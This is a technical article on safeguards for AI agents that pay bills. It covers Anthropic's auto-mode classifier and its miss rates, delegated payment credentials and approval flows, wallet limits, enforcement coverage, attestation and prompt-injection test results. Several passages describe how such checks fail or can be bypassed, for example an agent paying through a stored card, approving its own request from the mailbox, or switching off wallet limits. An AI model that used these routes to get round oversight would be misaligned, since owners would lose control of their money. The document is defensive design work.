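The automated reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which blocked 89% of the planted commands that most testers approved, works without a complete set of rules. Anthropic's engineering post describes an early version that ran on the company's Sonnet 4.6 model. Fixed lists first let through actions that can't do much harm, such as reading files or editing them inside the project folder. An AI classifier then judges the rest.

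The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's explanations, because they might lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool results, because hostile text usually arrives in them. Written instructions describe more than twenty kinds of action to block, some exceptions, and the systems the user trusts. Users can edit all three.

A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged:

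| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real cases of overreach missed | Simulated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but also allows some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but then treated weak evidence of consent as sufficient. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't permit the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

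When the classifier blocks a call, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row or 20 in total, the agent has to stop and a person takes over. The post doesn't include the time per decision, but based on the first stage's error rate, about one ordinary call in twelve also needed the slower stage.

Auto mode is for programming, but a payment classifier could use the same design. It would receive the instruction to pay the usual bills and a proposed payment of 75 euros to the telephone company. It could identify that a lounge pass isn't a household bill, but not that the telephone normally costs 40 euros, because the design removes tool results, including the bill and the bank history. The payment server would have to supply the list of payees and their past amounts from its own records.

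### Fixed rules and model review compared

Yu and colleagues compared the two approaches directly. They rebuilt PolicyGuard, a design in which a model reads the whole conversation before each write, and ran it on the same 250 airline simulations as NOMOS:

| | Fixed rules | Model verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 47.6% | 47.2% |
| Tasks solved in all five attempts | 32% | 38% |
| Mean time per simulation | 21.3 seconds | 37.1 seconds |
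| Model calls for checking | 0 | 347 |

Both differences in success could be due to chance, so the verifier took 74% more time without clearly improving results. With a smaller model as the verifier, the share of tasks solved in all five attempts fell to 16%. The comparison covers only one airline's policy, and the developers of the fixed rules also built the rival system. An extra 16 seconds would matter little to a household, but a company with thousands of conversations a day would pay for extra model calls in every one.

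A fixed rule gives the same result every time, so an error in it recurs until someone corrects it. For example, NOMOS's rule on basic-economy tickets also blocked cabin upgrades that the airline allows. Fixed rules also miss violations of clauses that nobody encoded. Of the 40 retail violations that NOMOS missed, 21 fell under two clauses that had no compiled rule.

A model's mistakes are harder to predict. In an audit of the handwritten rules that measured violations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed a sample of 160 writes and disagreed with the rules on 77. Based on the records, the model was wrong about 30 of these. In four cases, it decided that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed a 24-hour cancellation window. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but a line of code can check the window without making any. Another 43 disagreements depended on how to read the policy, such as whether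 one "yes" covers two changes.

The model was right about three others, which exposed two gaps in the handwritten rules. After Yu and colleagues filled those gaps, the measured share of retail violations under NOMOS rose from 3.3% to 6.9%. This suggests a good use for model review outside the payment path. A model can search old records for actions the rules should have stopped, and a person can check what it finds without delaying any payments.

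A system can also combine the two approaches to check an action before it runs. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), code checks the dates, amounts and counts in tool records, while a model answers fixed questions about the conversation, such as whether the user requested the action. An answer counts as "no" only if the model puts the probability of "yes" at 5% or less. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, the share solved in all three attempts rose by an average of 16.9 percentage points across eight agents. Much of that gain may come from a separate check that stops agents from giving up too early. On the airline tasks, which more directly test actions that change data, four of six agents improved and two got worse.

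After that system has sent a write back twice, it runs the agent's next proposal without any check. This keeps a mistaken reviewer from blocking the agent forever, but it would be dangerous for payments.

### The instruction, part by part

Most of the owner's sentence can become fixed rules, though each rule leaves something to judge:

| Words | Rule that code can check | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
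| "Pay" | The agent may call only `pay_bill`, once for each invoice | Whether the company delivered what it charged for |
| "my" | The customer number matches the owner's records | Whether a bill without a number belongs to the household |
| "usual" | The payee is on the list, and the amount is at most 25% above that company's recent average | Whether a trip abroad explains a higher telephone bill |
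| "bills" | The payment matches an unpaid invoice | Whether a letter is a bill, a reminder or an advertisement |
| "ask me if anything looks wrong" | A payment within the owner's limits waits if it fails one of these tests | Whether something else about the bill is odd |

The owner chose the 25%, and another household might prefer a different figure. Under the original limits, a 75-euro telephone bill would be paid automatically even though the usual amount is 40 euros, but the new rule holds it. Checking the customer number also catches the 80-euro electricity bill meant for another household.

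A model can help with the right-hand column if its answer can hold a payment but not release one. If hostile text in a bill causes the model to miss a problem, the payment still has to pass every fixed rule. This arrangement also makes a cautious model practical. If it raised false alarms as often as the first stage of Anthropic's classifier, a household with ten bills a month would get roughly one needless request a month.

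The owner's answers can then improve the rules. Yan suggests that software look for patterns in repeated approvals and propose a narrower rule for the owner to confirm. If the owner approves a higher telephone bill two months in a row because the price has gone up, the software could include in its next request an offer to raise the expected amount for that company alone.

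## Delegated authority and requests for approval

The household's rules protect the account only if the agent can't pay by another route. An agent that knew the owner's banking password could bypass the payment server, log in to the bank's website and pay anyone. The owner could shut it out only by changing the password. The agent therefore needs its own authority, narrower than the owner's and easy to withdraw.

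### What a credential can express

Many services handle delegated authority through OAuth, a standard that lets a program use part of an account without the owner's password. The owner logs in to an authorization server, which the service may run itself, and approves the program's request for access. The server then issues an access token, a piece of data that the program presents with each call to the service.

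A basic token carries scopes, which are short labels such as `read_balance` or `payments`. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, point out that a scope can cover reading a profile but is too coarse for transferring 45 euros to one merchant. Their standard adds a field called `authorization_details`, which could describe the household's electricity payment like this:

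```json
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
  "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "80.00" },
  "creditorName": "Electricity Company",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "DE02100100109307118603" }
}
```

The account owner can grant all or part of the requested access. The authorization server must refuse a request with an unknown type or field, so a misspelled limit causes an error instead of producing a token without the limit. Each bank defines its own types, so a household can ask for "up to 100 euros to anyone on my list" only if its bank has a type that can express it.

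Even a precise credential only states a limit. Some component still has to compare each action with it, often using information that the credential doesn't contain:

| Limit | What the credential can hold | What each payment still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Named payees | The permitted account numbers | A comparison with the account being paid |
| Amount per payment | The ceiling | A comparison with the amount being sent |
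| Total spending | The ceiling and the period | A running total, including payments in progress |
| One payment per invoice | The invoice number | A record of invoices already paid |
| Expiry | The time it ends | A look at the clock |
| Revocation | Nothing, because it happens later | A query to whoever issued the credential |

A common safeguard ties a token to a secret key, so someone who steals only the token can't use it. Silverlock notes that the proof made with this key covers a request's method and address but not its contents. Faulty software could change 80 euros to 800 in a request and the proof would still be valid.

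Only the payment server has a credential for the bank, so the agent needs only a weaker one for the payment server. Silverlock recommends issuing a new credential for each task that expires when the task ends. For the weekly bills, the agent could receive a credential that permits only `pay_bill` and lasts ten minutes. The owner could also pay the bills from a separate account without an overdraft. If that account held 300 euros, the owner could lose at most 300 euros before adding more money, even if every other check failed.

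### Taking authority back

Revocation takes effect at a service only when the service receives notice of it. Some tokens contain everything a service needs to validate them, so the service may never contact the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol* (Bertocci and Campbell, 2023) gives an example of such a token that lasts 2,800 seconds. If the owner revoked it after one minute, a service that checked only its contents could accept it for another 45 minutes.

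The alternative is introspection, in which the service checks with the authorization server whether a token is still active. This adds a query to each call, and the service has to reject the call if the server doesn't respond. The household's payment server can look up the agent's credential in its own records before every payment, so revocation there takes effect immediately. Revocation should also cancel requests that are waiting for approval. Otherwise the owner could revoke the agent's access and later approve one of its old payments by accident.

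### How a service asks for more

A valid token may not be enough for a particular action. Bertocci and Campbell describe a shop that accepts an ordinary login for small purchases but requires a stronger one above a certain price. Under their standard, the shop refuses the request with the error `insufficient_user_authentication` and adds one or both of two fields. The `acr_values` field lists the acceptable kinds of login, and `max_age` gives the maximum number of seconds since the owner last logged in. The client sends the owner to the authorization server, obtains a new token and repeats the request. If the owner can't log in as required, the authorization server should return an error, because the shop would refuse another inadequate token and the client would repeat the process.

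A fresh login shows that the owner was present, but not that they agreed to this payment. Newer proposals cover missing authority as well:

- Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, defines `insufficient_authorization_details` for a token that lacks the necessary permission. The service can return a ready-made description of that permission for the client to request.
- Rosomakho, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge*, define `transaction_authorization_required` for an action that needs approval of its own.
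- Schrock (2026), in *Evidence Challenge*, lets a service list which signed approvals of the exact action are still missing.

All three are internet drafts, proposals that lapse after six months unless somebody renews them. Rosomakho and colleagues' draft expires on 27 December 2026.

Clients should treat an error that requires a fresh login differently from one that requires broader permission. The owner can log in again in seconds, but a broader permission may remain in force long after the task that prompted it. Silverlock would never widen a running task's authority, so the agent would have to stop and the owner would have to authorise a new task. That is inconvenient, but it prevents hostile text in a bill from leading to a series of requests for more access.

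### A 120-euro bill waits for the owner

A gas bill for 120 euros arrives from a company on the household's list. It exceeds the 100-euro limit for automatic payments, so the payment server holds the payment after checking the other rules. The server saves the complete request, including the account number from the owner's list, the invoice and the idempotency key. The agent receives a pending approval with the address `/approvals/319`. If the agent submits the same invoice again, the server returns that address instead of creating a second request.

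The payment server then notifies the owner through an app on their phone. Meanwhile, the client checks the address for changes, which programmers call polling. Rosomakho and colleagues set a default interval of five seconds and let the server tell a client to slow down. Once an hour is enough for a gas bill. The client may find any of these statuses:

| Status | What has happened | What the client does |
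|---|---|---|
| `pending` | The owner hasn't answered | Checks again later |
| `approved` | The owner has accepted, but the bank hasn't confirmed the payment | Keeps the bill open and checks again |
| `paid` | The bank has confirmed the payment | Marks the bill as paid |
| `rejected` | The owner has refused | Stops and doesn't submit the invoice again |
| `expired` | The deadline has passed without an answer | Stops and reports that the bill is unpaid |
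| `void` | The bill, the payee's details or the policy has changed | Stops, because any new payment needs a new request |

An `approved` payment may not be `paid`, because the bank may reject it or fail to answer after the owner has agreed to it. The payment server handles these cases like any other fault or unknown outcome.

Rejection and expiry also need separate statuses, because an owner who rejects the gas bill may have found a mistake, while one who doesn't answer may be on a flight. Rosomakho and colleagues use different error codes for the two. Their example request expires after five minutes, which suits someone waiting for a purchase to go through. The household could allow two days and send one reminder, as long as the deadline falls before the bill is due.

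### Keeping the agent out of the approval

The household's payment server writes the request for approval, because the agent might misdescribe the bill. The agent shouldn't report the answer either, since it could mistake "fine, I'll look at it later" for consent. In the draft by Rosomakho and colleagues, the service that will carry out the action describes it in a signed message, called a challenge. The agent may pass on the challenge but can't alter it without invalidating the signature. The authorization server must base the approval on the signed details and treat anything the agent adds as unreliable.

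How the owner answers a request for approval matters as much as what the request says. A household agent that reads bills in the owner's mailbox would also see an approval link sent there. It could then approve its own request unless the page also required something only the owner has. Sending a notification to a phone the agent can't operate, then requiring a fingerprint, prevents this.

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) proposes a separate confirmation server where account owners approve an agent's actions. When an agent tries to book a flight, for example, the airline replies with status code 202 and three web addresses. The owner's browser opens the first, where the owner logs in to the confirmation server. The server uses the second to fetch the signed details from the airline, and the agent polls the third for the result. The owner sees the flight, date and price. If they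 accept, the server adds its own signature and returns the details to the airline.

Rosenberg and colleagues would also let owners choose an outside company to run the confirmation server, so that owners could approve actions from many services in one place. They expect this to be controversial, since each service would have to trust that company. For bank transfers, they suggest having the owner enter the account numbers and amount on the bank's own page, so that the agent learns only that the transfer took place.

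CHEQ is a design sketch, so a bank could not adopt it today. The draft expired on 22 April 2026, and its sections on message formats and protocol details contain only placeholders.

The two proposals also differ in what happens after approval. In CHEQ, the service completes the request it held. Under Rosomakho and colleagues' draft, the authorization server issues a new token for the approved action, and the agent resends the request with that token. The service then has to compare the new request with the approved details. Otherwise, the agent could get approval to pay 120 euros and then request a payment of 420. The household's payment server doesn't need this comparison because it executes the request it saved.

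### One approval, one payment

Like LeanGuard's designers, Rosomakho and colleagues tie each approval to one exact action. The challenge and the resulting token carry the same transaction identifier. The authorization server may narrow what the service asked for but must not broaden it. The token should be short-lived (120 seconds in their example). They recommend that services accept the token only once if the action is unsafe to repeat.

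A single-use approval must cover one payment, even if the request has to be sent more than once. Suppose the owner approves the gas bill and the payment server sends the payment, but the bank's reply goes missing. The server must be able to resend the request with the same idempotency key. If the bank treated every second use of an approval token as an attack, it would refuse this safe retry and the outcome would remain unknown. The approval should therefore be linked to the idempotency key, so that the server can retry the request without being able to make a second payment.

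A short approval lifetime limits the damage from later changes but doesn't prevent it. The gas company might send a corrected bill a minute after the owner approves the first. The draft has no rule for that case. The household's server cancels an approval if the invoice, the amount, the payee's account number or the relevant rule changes, or if the owner withdraws the approval. A change to the account balance doesn't cancel it, although the bank may still reject the payment for lack of funds.

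### Showing the consequence

In the November 2026 study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved the fewest unsafe requests when the display was organised around the consequence of the action.

The consequence display begins with the user's original instruction, word for word. It shows the history of the task next to the exact tool, file and recipient, which are taken from a trusted log and not from the agent's own description. Just above the buttons, a sentence combines the history with these details, such as that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers can open the log entries behind that sentence. The display leaves the decision to the reviewer and doesn't label the action a violation.

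The most useful comparison is with the volunteers who saw the same facts as a log in time order:

| Unsafe requests | Approved with the log | Approved with the consequence display |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39 of 120 | 29 of 120 |
| The action itself broke the instruction | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Only earlier steps revealed the problem | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| The task had 12 steps | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
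| The problem depended on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

These differences are tentative because the last three groups overlap, all the groups are small, and Hossain and colleagues hadn't registered their analysis in advance. The result for chains of steps suggests that one sentence may be too short to explain how a file passed through several others. Volunteers with the consequence display answered 81.7% of questions about the requests correctly, compared with 76.7% for the log and 57.1% for the short prompt. They found the display about as demanding as the log and much more demanding than the short prompt.

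The sentences shown to the volunteers were always correct, but a real system has to work out the consequence itself. In a separate test with scripted cases, the monitor that tracks where files come from identified 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the information to judge the other six. When the monitor could also block actions, one small model's unauthorised actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 attacked runs, while the number of harmless runs it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. No person took part in that test, so software can stop many of these actions before anyone has to review them. Hossain and colleagues haven't yet tested whether reviewers notice when the sentence is wrong.

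For the gas bill, the payment server could write: "This pays 120 euros to your gas company. You usually pay 95. No other payment for this invoice exists." The owner can check each statement against the bank's records, and the comparison with the usual amount may prompt them to look more closely at the bill.

### MetaMask's two modes and Cobo's three outcomes

MetaMask's Agent Wallet gives an agent a cryptocurrency wallet separate from the owner's main one. MetaMask's *Architecture* describes two modes for a version in which the company's servers manage the keys. In Guard mode, the owner sets a spending limit for any 24-hour period and lists the permitted networks, addresses and recipients. The owner must approve any transaction outside these limits and any increase in the spending limit. Beast mode removes the limits and lists, and requires approval only when a scan flags a transaction as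 malicious or a contract as risky.

A transaction that needs approval enters the `AWAITING_MFA` state, and the agent receives a `pollingId`. Owners who signed in with a QR code get a notification on their phone. Those who signed in with Google or an email address get a link by email, which could be unsafe if the agent can read that mailbox.

Cobo's engine can allow an operation, deny it or hold it for approval. It checks whether the owner has permitted this type of operation, then applies the detailed rules, then checks the spending totals. A denial at any stage stops the process.

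| The household's case | MetaMask, Guard mode | MetaMask, Beast mode | Cobo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 euros, within every limit | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| 120 euros, above the limit for automatic payments | Waits if it exceeds the 24-hour limit | Runs | Waits, if the owner has set such a rule |
| 600 euros, above the ceiling | Waits if it exceeds the 24-hour limit | Runs | Denied, if the owner has set such a rule |

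The table assumes that MetaMask's scan finds nothing wrong. In Guard mode, the 600-euro payment triggers another approval request, which a tired owner may grant. Cobo can enforce an absolute ceiling, so its design fits the household's policy better. An owner who trades often and wants to be able to approve exceptions may prefer Guard mode.

Both designs have a weak point. An owner can switch MetaMask's mode with one command, and the company doesn't list that switch among the actions that need approval. If the switch doesn't need approval, an agent that can run commands could turn off the limits. Cobo executes an operation automatically once the owner approves it, but its description of the process doesn't include a second policy check at that point. If approval takes a day, the spending totals may have changed by then.

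### Signed payment mandates

MetaMask and Cobo each enforce limits inside their own systems. A shop or card network outside those systems can't verify what the owner allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this with mandates, signed statements of authority that other companies can check. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group that develops login standards, is using AP2 and a related design from Mastercard as starting points for its own specifications.

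AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines two linked mandates. The checkout mandate shows the seller what the agent may buy, and the payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment what it may pay. If the owner is present, they approve the final order on a trusted screen, which must not rely on an AI model. Otherwise, the owner approves in advance an "open" mandate that sets limits. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for one purchase, and the companies involved check it against those limits.

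With the limits defined in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the household's electricity payments might look like this, leaving out the agent's key and the link to the checkout mandate:

```json
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [{ "id": "electricity-1", "name": "Electricity Company" }] },
    { "type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "EUR", "max": 10000 },
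    { "type": "payment.agent_recurrence",
      "frequency": "MONTHLY", "max_occurrences": 12 },
    { "type": "payment.budget", "currency": "EUR", "max": 1000.00 }
  ]
}
```

AP2's two values called `max` seem to use different units. AP2 defines the amount range in cents, so 10000 means 100 euros, but its example budget appears to use whole units of currency. One example of an amount range also uses 100.50, which contradicts the definition. A program that read 10000 as euros would raise the owner's limit a hundredfold, so developers need to test such values before relying on them.

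The mandate holds only the budget's ceiling, so something else also has to keep track of the total spent. AP2's standard constraints don't cover the household's limit of 150 euros in any 24 hours across all payees. Developers can define a new constraint for it, but the payment server would still have to enforce the limit. Bank transfers are also an obstacle, because AP2's first version supports cards and similar methods and leaves real-time transfers for later.

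### Linking a charge to a task

In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) argues that accurate records may fail to settle a dispute. In Luitel's example, a person asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The shop has an order from the person's account, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge, but nothing in these records connects the charge to the task. The shop may have accepted a valid token that the person approved weeks earlier.

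Luitel proposes giving each task a random reference that every company stores with its part of the transaction. The agent's provider would sign a record linking that reference to the owner, the agent and the limits of the task, and the shop would check those limits before accepting the order. Each company would keep its records in a form that reveals later changes. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require certain agents to keep records of their actions, but Luitel notes that the bill doesn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

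AP2 supplies part of that chain. Both mandates contain a hash of the same order (a code calculated from the order's contents), so an investigator can match the payment to the purchase. Signed receipts then record whether each company accepted its mandate. *Google Donates Its Agentic Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* (Nawrocki, 2026) dates the version with open mandates to April 2026. That version predates Luitel's article, but its documentation acknowledges some of the same gaps. AP2 doesn't specify how long companies must keep the evidence or how an investigator retrieves it. Its developers write that an automatic way to retrieve checkout mandates would be very useful, and they suggest how a later version might provide one.

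AP2 would stop the shirt purchase if the shop required a signed mandate and the person had never signed one for clothes. But if they had signed an open mandate the week before for any shirt under $30, the agent could use it despite the new instruction, and every signature would be valid. AP2 links the charge to the mandate but leaves the agent's developer to translate the person's words into a mandate. It recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which makes this kind of reuse less likely.

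In one version of AP2, the agent's provider signs the mandates with its own key instead of the user's. The evidence of the user's consent then comes from a company that may be a party to a dispute.

The household can make its own records easier to connect by having the payment server create a random reference for each bill. The server stores the reference with the instruction, the policy version, the approval and the idempotency key. It also puts the reference in the transfer's message field, next to the invoice number, so that it appears on the bank statement and in the gas company's records. If the owner later disputes the 120 euros, all three parties can find the same payment, and the server can produce the matching approval.

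## Showing that the safety layer applies

Suppose the household's owner rents the agent and the payment server from a company that promises "this agent is protected". The owner can't inspect the server, and a year without a bad payment proves little, because the policy check may never have had anything to block. The promise also combines five claims, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What that evidence leaves open |
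|---|---|---|
| Every consequential route passes the enforcement point | An inventory of routes, with a test call on each | Routes missing from the inventory |
| The stated program and policy version are running | Attestation | Whether the program and the policy are any good |
| The rules decide correctly | An audit of each rule, a formal proof, attack tests | Untested cases, and facts that the proof takes as given |
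| A broken check blocks the action | A test with the policy service switched off | Faults that nobody tried |
| Records show what happened | Signed decision records that match the bank's | Events that neither party recorded |

One of these claims can be false even when the others are true. For example, the server might run the right program under the right policy while the agent bypasses it by spending money through a shop that has stored the owner's card.

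### Listing the routes

Coverage is the share of consequential actions, and of routes to them, that pass through the enforcement point. To measure it, somebody first has to list the routes, and the agent's list of tools is only a start. The household's inventory might begin like this:

| Route | What stops an unchecked payment |
|---|---|
| `pay_bill` on the payment server | The policy check |
| The bank's website, in a browser that the agent controls | The agent has no password, provided that the browser hasn't saved it |
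| A shop that has stored the owner's card | Nothing, unless the owner removes the card |
| A direct debit that the agent sets up on a supplier's site | Nothing, unless the bank lets the owner block new direct debits |
| Code that the agent writes and runs | The code has no credential for the bank |

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) gives a general list of 15 paths by which an agent's software can affect the world. They include network calls to a tool, programs the agent starts, background processes that outlive the call that started them, and jobs the agent hands to a scheduler. Five of the 15, including background processes and scheduled jobs, escape every kind of control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles access to files and networks.

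They then ran 15 fixed actions through real agent software and compared each control's own log with a separate record from the kernel. A gateway combined with the agent software's permission checks covered all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions, such as direct network connections and file writes. ActPlane, a control that works inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. Together, the two approaches would have missed only one action, though the researchers didn't test the combination.

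The researchers chose the actions, which used only four of the 15 paths, so seven out of 15 is not an estimate of coverage in daily use. An action also counted as "checked" if it passed through the control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

An inventory based on tool descriptions can be wrong from the start. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) built eight malicious tools that kept the descriptions and visible functions of honest ones. Their rules classified 88% of 16 tools correctly using evidence of what each tool did when it ran. The design assumes that its own enforcement works, so this evidence doesn't show whether it does.

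Developers can also forget to apply the policy check, which many put in a wrapper, a piece of code around each tool. *Stop Means Stop* (2026), a study of such controls, points out that a tool without its wrapper runs unchecked and produces no error. It recommends having the operating system block network traffic that bypasses the check, which catches unwrapped tools if they act over the network. The household gets similar protection by keeping the bank credential on the payment server, since an unwrapped tool then has no credential to pay with.

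### Gaps in product documents

A product's documentation can reveal gaps before anyone runs a test. MetaMask says that supported transactions in its Agent Wallet go through a "mandatory" series of steps, including a simulation and a threat scan. On its architecture page, MetaMask says that the service "may" simulate a transaction, scan it and evaluate policies. Both descriptions could be accurate if some transactions are unsupported, but an owner can't tell which transactions skip a step. MetaMask also says in one place that the wallet automatically rejects malicious transactions, and in another that it holds them for approval.

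The limits also depend on the type of wallet. According to the architecture page, trading modes apply only to wallets whose keys MetaMask's servers manage. MetaMask's *Trading modes* says every wallet has a mode, but that policy-based approval for wallets with the owner's own keys is "coming soon". An owner with such a wallet therefore shouldn't rely on Guard mode yet. For wallets managed by the servers, the same page says that switching to Beast mode, which drops most limits, requires the owner's approval, so an agent can't remove those limits alone.

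Guard mode's 24-hour spending limit also has gaps. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*, the total leaves out certain signatures, including a kind that lets someone else withdraw tokens later. The total can also be imprecise when transactions don't go through MetaMask's servers. MetaMask tells owners to rely on their lists of permitted addresses for spending it can't track reliably.

Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, documents a similar gap. Its transfer limit caps how many digital dollars and euros an agent can move through Circle but doesn't restrict which contracts (programs on a blockchain) the agent can call. Circle advises owners to add a list of permitted contracts.

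### Test calls that must fail

An owner can test a route by sending a call that the policy forbids. The test should do no harm if the check turns out to be broken, so the household's owner could send money only to their own accounts:

- Add a savings account to the payee list and send it 501 euros. The 500-euro ceiling should block the payment.
- Send 1 euro to another of the owner's accounts that isn't on the list. The payee rule should block it.
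- Send 1 euro to the listed savings account. This payment should go through.

A test that attempts a forbidden payment passes only if the agent receives the expected denial, the server records it, and no money leaves the account. Toyoda and colleagues use the same method before each measurement. Their software sends an action that the policy must deny, and starts measuring only after the control has refused it and the record of the refusal has arrived. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would appear to have a gap. The software also compares later denials with the kernel's record, in case a "denied" action took effect anyway.

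The permitted payment matters because a server that refused everything would pass the other two tests. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026), a defence that stopped all 750 attacks also blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool.

Circle's spending policies don't work on its test network, so an owner has to test them with real money. To keep the risk small, the owner can set a limit of one dollar and try to send two dollars to another of their own addresses.

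Each refusal shows that one rule worked on one route at one moment. The owner or the provider should repeat the tests on every route after each update to the agent, the server or the policy.

### Proving which program is running

Even a daily test can't show which program handled the payments in between. Attestation can help, because it provides signed proof, usually from hardware, of which program is running on a machine. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, applied it to guardrails, programs that screen what an agent receives, does or writes. A developer can use their system to prove that a published guardrail ran, while keeping the agent itself private:

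1. The developer loads the guardrail and its surrounding code into an isolated part of a cloud machine. The platform computes a hash of that code, known as its measurement.
2. The private agent loads afterwards. The measured code controls everything that the agent receives and sends.
3. For each answer, the measured code computes a hash of the user's request and the answer. The platform signs this hash together with the measurement.
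4. The user works out the expected measurement from the published code, then compares it and the hash with the signed document.

Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the answer in another 100. Verification detected every change. The isolated version took 34% longer on average. It ran on a machine that cost about 19 cents an hour, compared with about 1 cent for an ordinary one.

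The platform would sign a valid attestation even if the guardrail made the wrong decision. In the same experiments, the content filter Llama Guard 3 found only 54% of the unsafe messages, and 41% of the messages that it flagged were safe. A dishonest developer can also study the published guardrail to find ways past it, or exploit a flaw in the measured code that lets the unmeasured agent skip the check. The researchers therefore warn developers not to advertise the system as proof of safety. Users also have to trust the cloud provider that signs the measurement.

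If the payment server loads its limits from a separate file after it starts, the measurement doesn't include the household's policy and is the same whether the ceiling is 500 euros or 5,000. The signed statement therefore has to include a hash of the policy. That hash can prove that the server used version 4 of the policy, but not that version 4 matches what the owner wanted.

The provider could also attest one server and send some payments through another. To prevent this, the system that holds the bank credential can release it only to a program with the approved measurement.

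Other designs attest different parts of an agent. *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a 2026 survey of such hardware, describes Omega, a platform that checks each tool call against a policy inside the protected environment. It also covers AttestMCP, an extension that lets the two sides of a Model Context Protocol connection verify each other's capabilities and messages. Jin and colleagues compare their work with a 2025 design by Schnabl and colleagues, in which hardware proves that the model a user is talking to has passed a particular audit. This proof gives some evidence about the model's behaviour, but only for what the audit tested.

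A matching hash is weaker evidence when the operator does the comparison alone. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) compares the model, the tools and the system prompt with approved versions just before the agent runs, and stops the agent if anything differs. But in its simulation, one process does the whole comparison and signs nothing, so an outsider would have to trust the operator's report of the result.

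### Auditing rules one at a time

A set of rules can improve overall results even if one rule is nearly always wrong. Reddy and colleagues found this when they audited the gates they had added to an airline agent. They measured each gate's precision, the share of its blocks that were correct. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but another gate had a precision of 5%, so about 19 of every 20 calls it blocked should have gone ahead.

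Precision doesn't count the violations that a gate lets through, so somebody has to review permitted calls as well. The household's rules may block only a handful of payments a year, too few for a useful estimate, so the owner could add invented bills for which the correct decision is known.

A second program can catch some errors automatically. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes Oathpost, a service that decides whether agents' tool calls may run. Oathpost evaluates every policy with two separate engines and makes no decision if their results differ on any rule. This can expose a bug in one engine but not a mistake in the policy, because both engines apply the same text.

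### What LeanGuard's proof covers

A proof can cover every possible case, including those nobody thought to test. Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs about a program. They defined what LeanGuard's rules mean in formal logic, separately from the program. They then proved that if LeanGuard returns "allow", the call satisfies the policy under that definition. The theorem covers every policy and every combination of call, account state and history.

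The computer checks the proofs whenever someone builds a policy, and a script rejects any theorem that relies on an unproved placeholder. This is strong evidence about the program's logic. Whether it protects a household also depends on things outside the theorem:

| Possible mistake | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| The program treats "ever since the approval" as "at some time since the approval" | Yes |
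| The program treats a failed lookup as permission | Yes |
| Somebody typed 5,000 instead of 500 in the policy | No, the proof takes the policy as given |
| The server reads last month's payee list | No, the proof takes the account data as given |
| The agent pays through a shop with a stored card | No, the proof covers only calls that reach LeanGuard |
| Software records "fine, I'll look at it later" as approval | No, the proof starts from the approval record |

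Some of these problems appeared in LeanGuard's own tests. An AI tool drafted the 45 customer-service rules before people reviewed and corrected them, and two of the rules are stricter than the companies' written policies. The researchers also examined 88 runs that the reviewing AI model had flagged despite LeanGuard's checks. They found requirements missing from the rules, approval records that the test software had created incorrectly, and mistakes by the reviewing model.

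Proofs of this kind are still rare. None of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed came with a proof that its enforcement was correct. FORGE and one other had a formal analysis of the design, but nobody had verified the code.

### No successful attacks in 720 attempts

Attack tests examine the model and its safeguards together. For the launch of auto mode as a default, Anthropic commissioned a test from an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which hid hostile instructions in material that coding agents read. The firm used 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen and ran each 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

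That doesn't mean the true success rate is zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```text
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n
```

With 720 independent attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. But 10 runs of one scenario try the same trick on the same model. If the model recognises a forged notice once, it will probably recognise it the other nine times. In the extreme case, the repeats add no information and the sample consists of 72 scenarios:

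| Assumption about the 10 runs of a scenario | Effective sample | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
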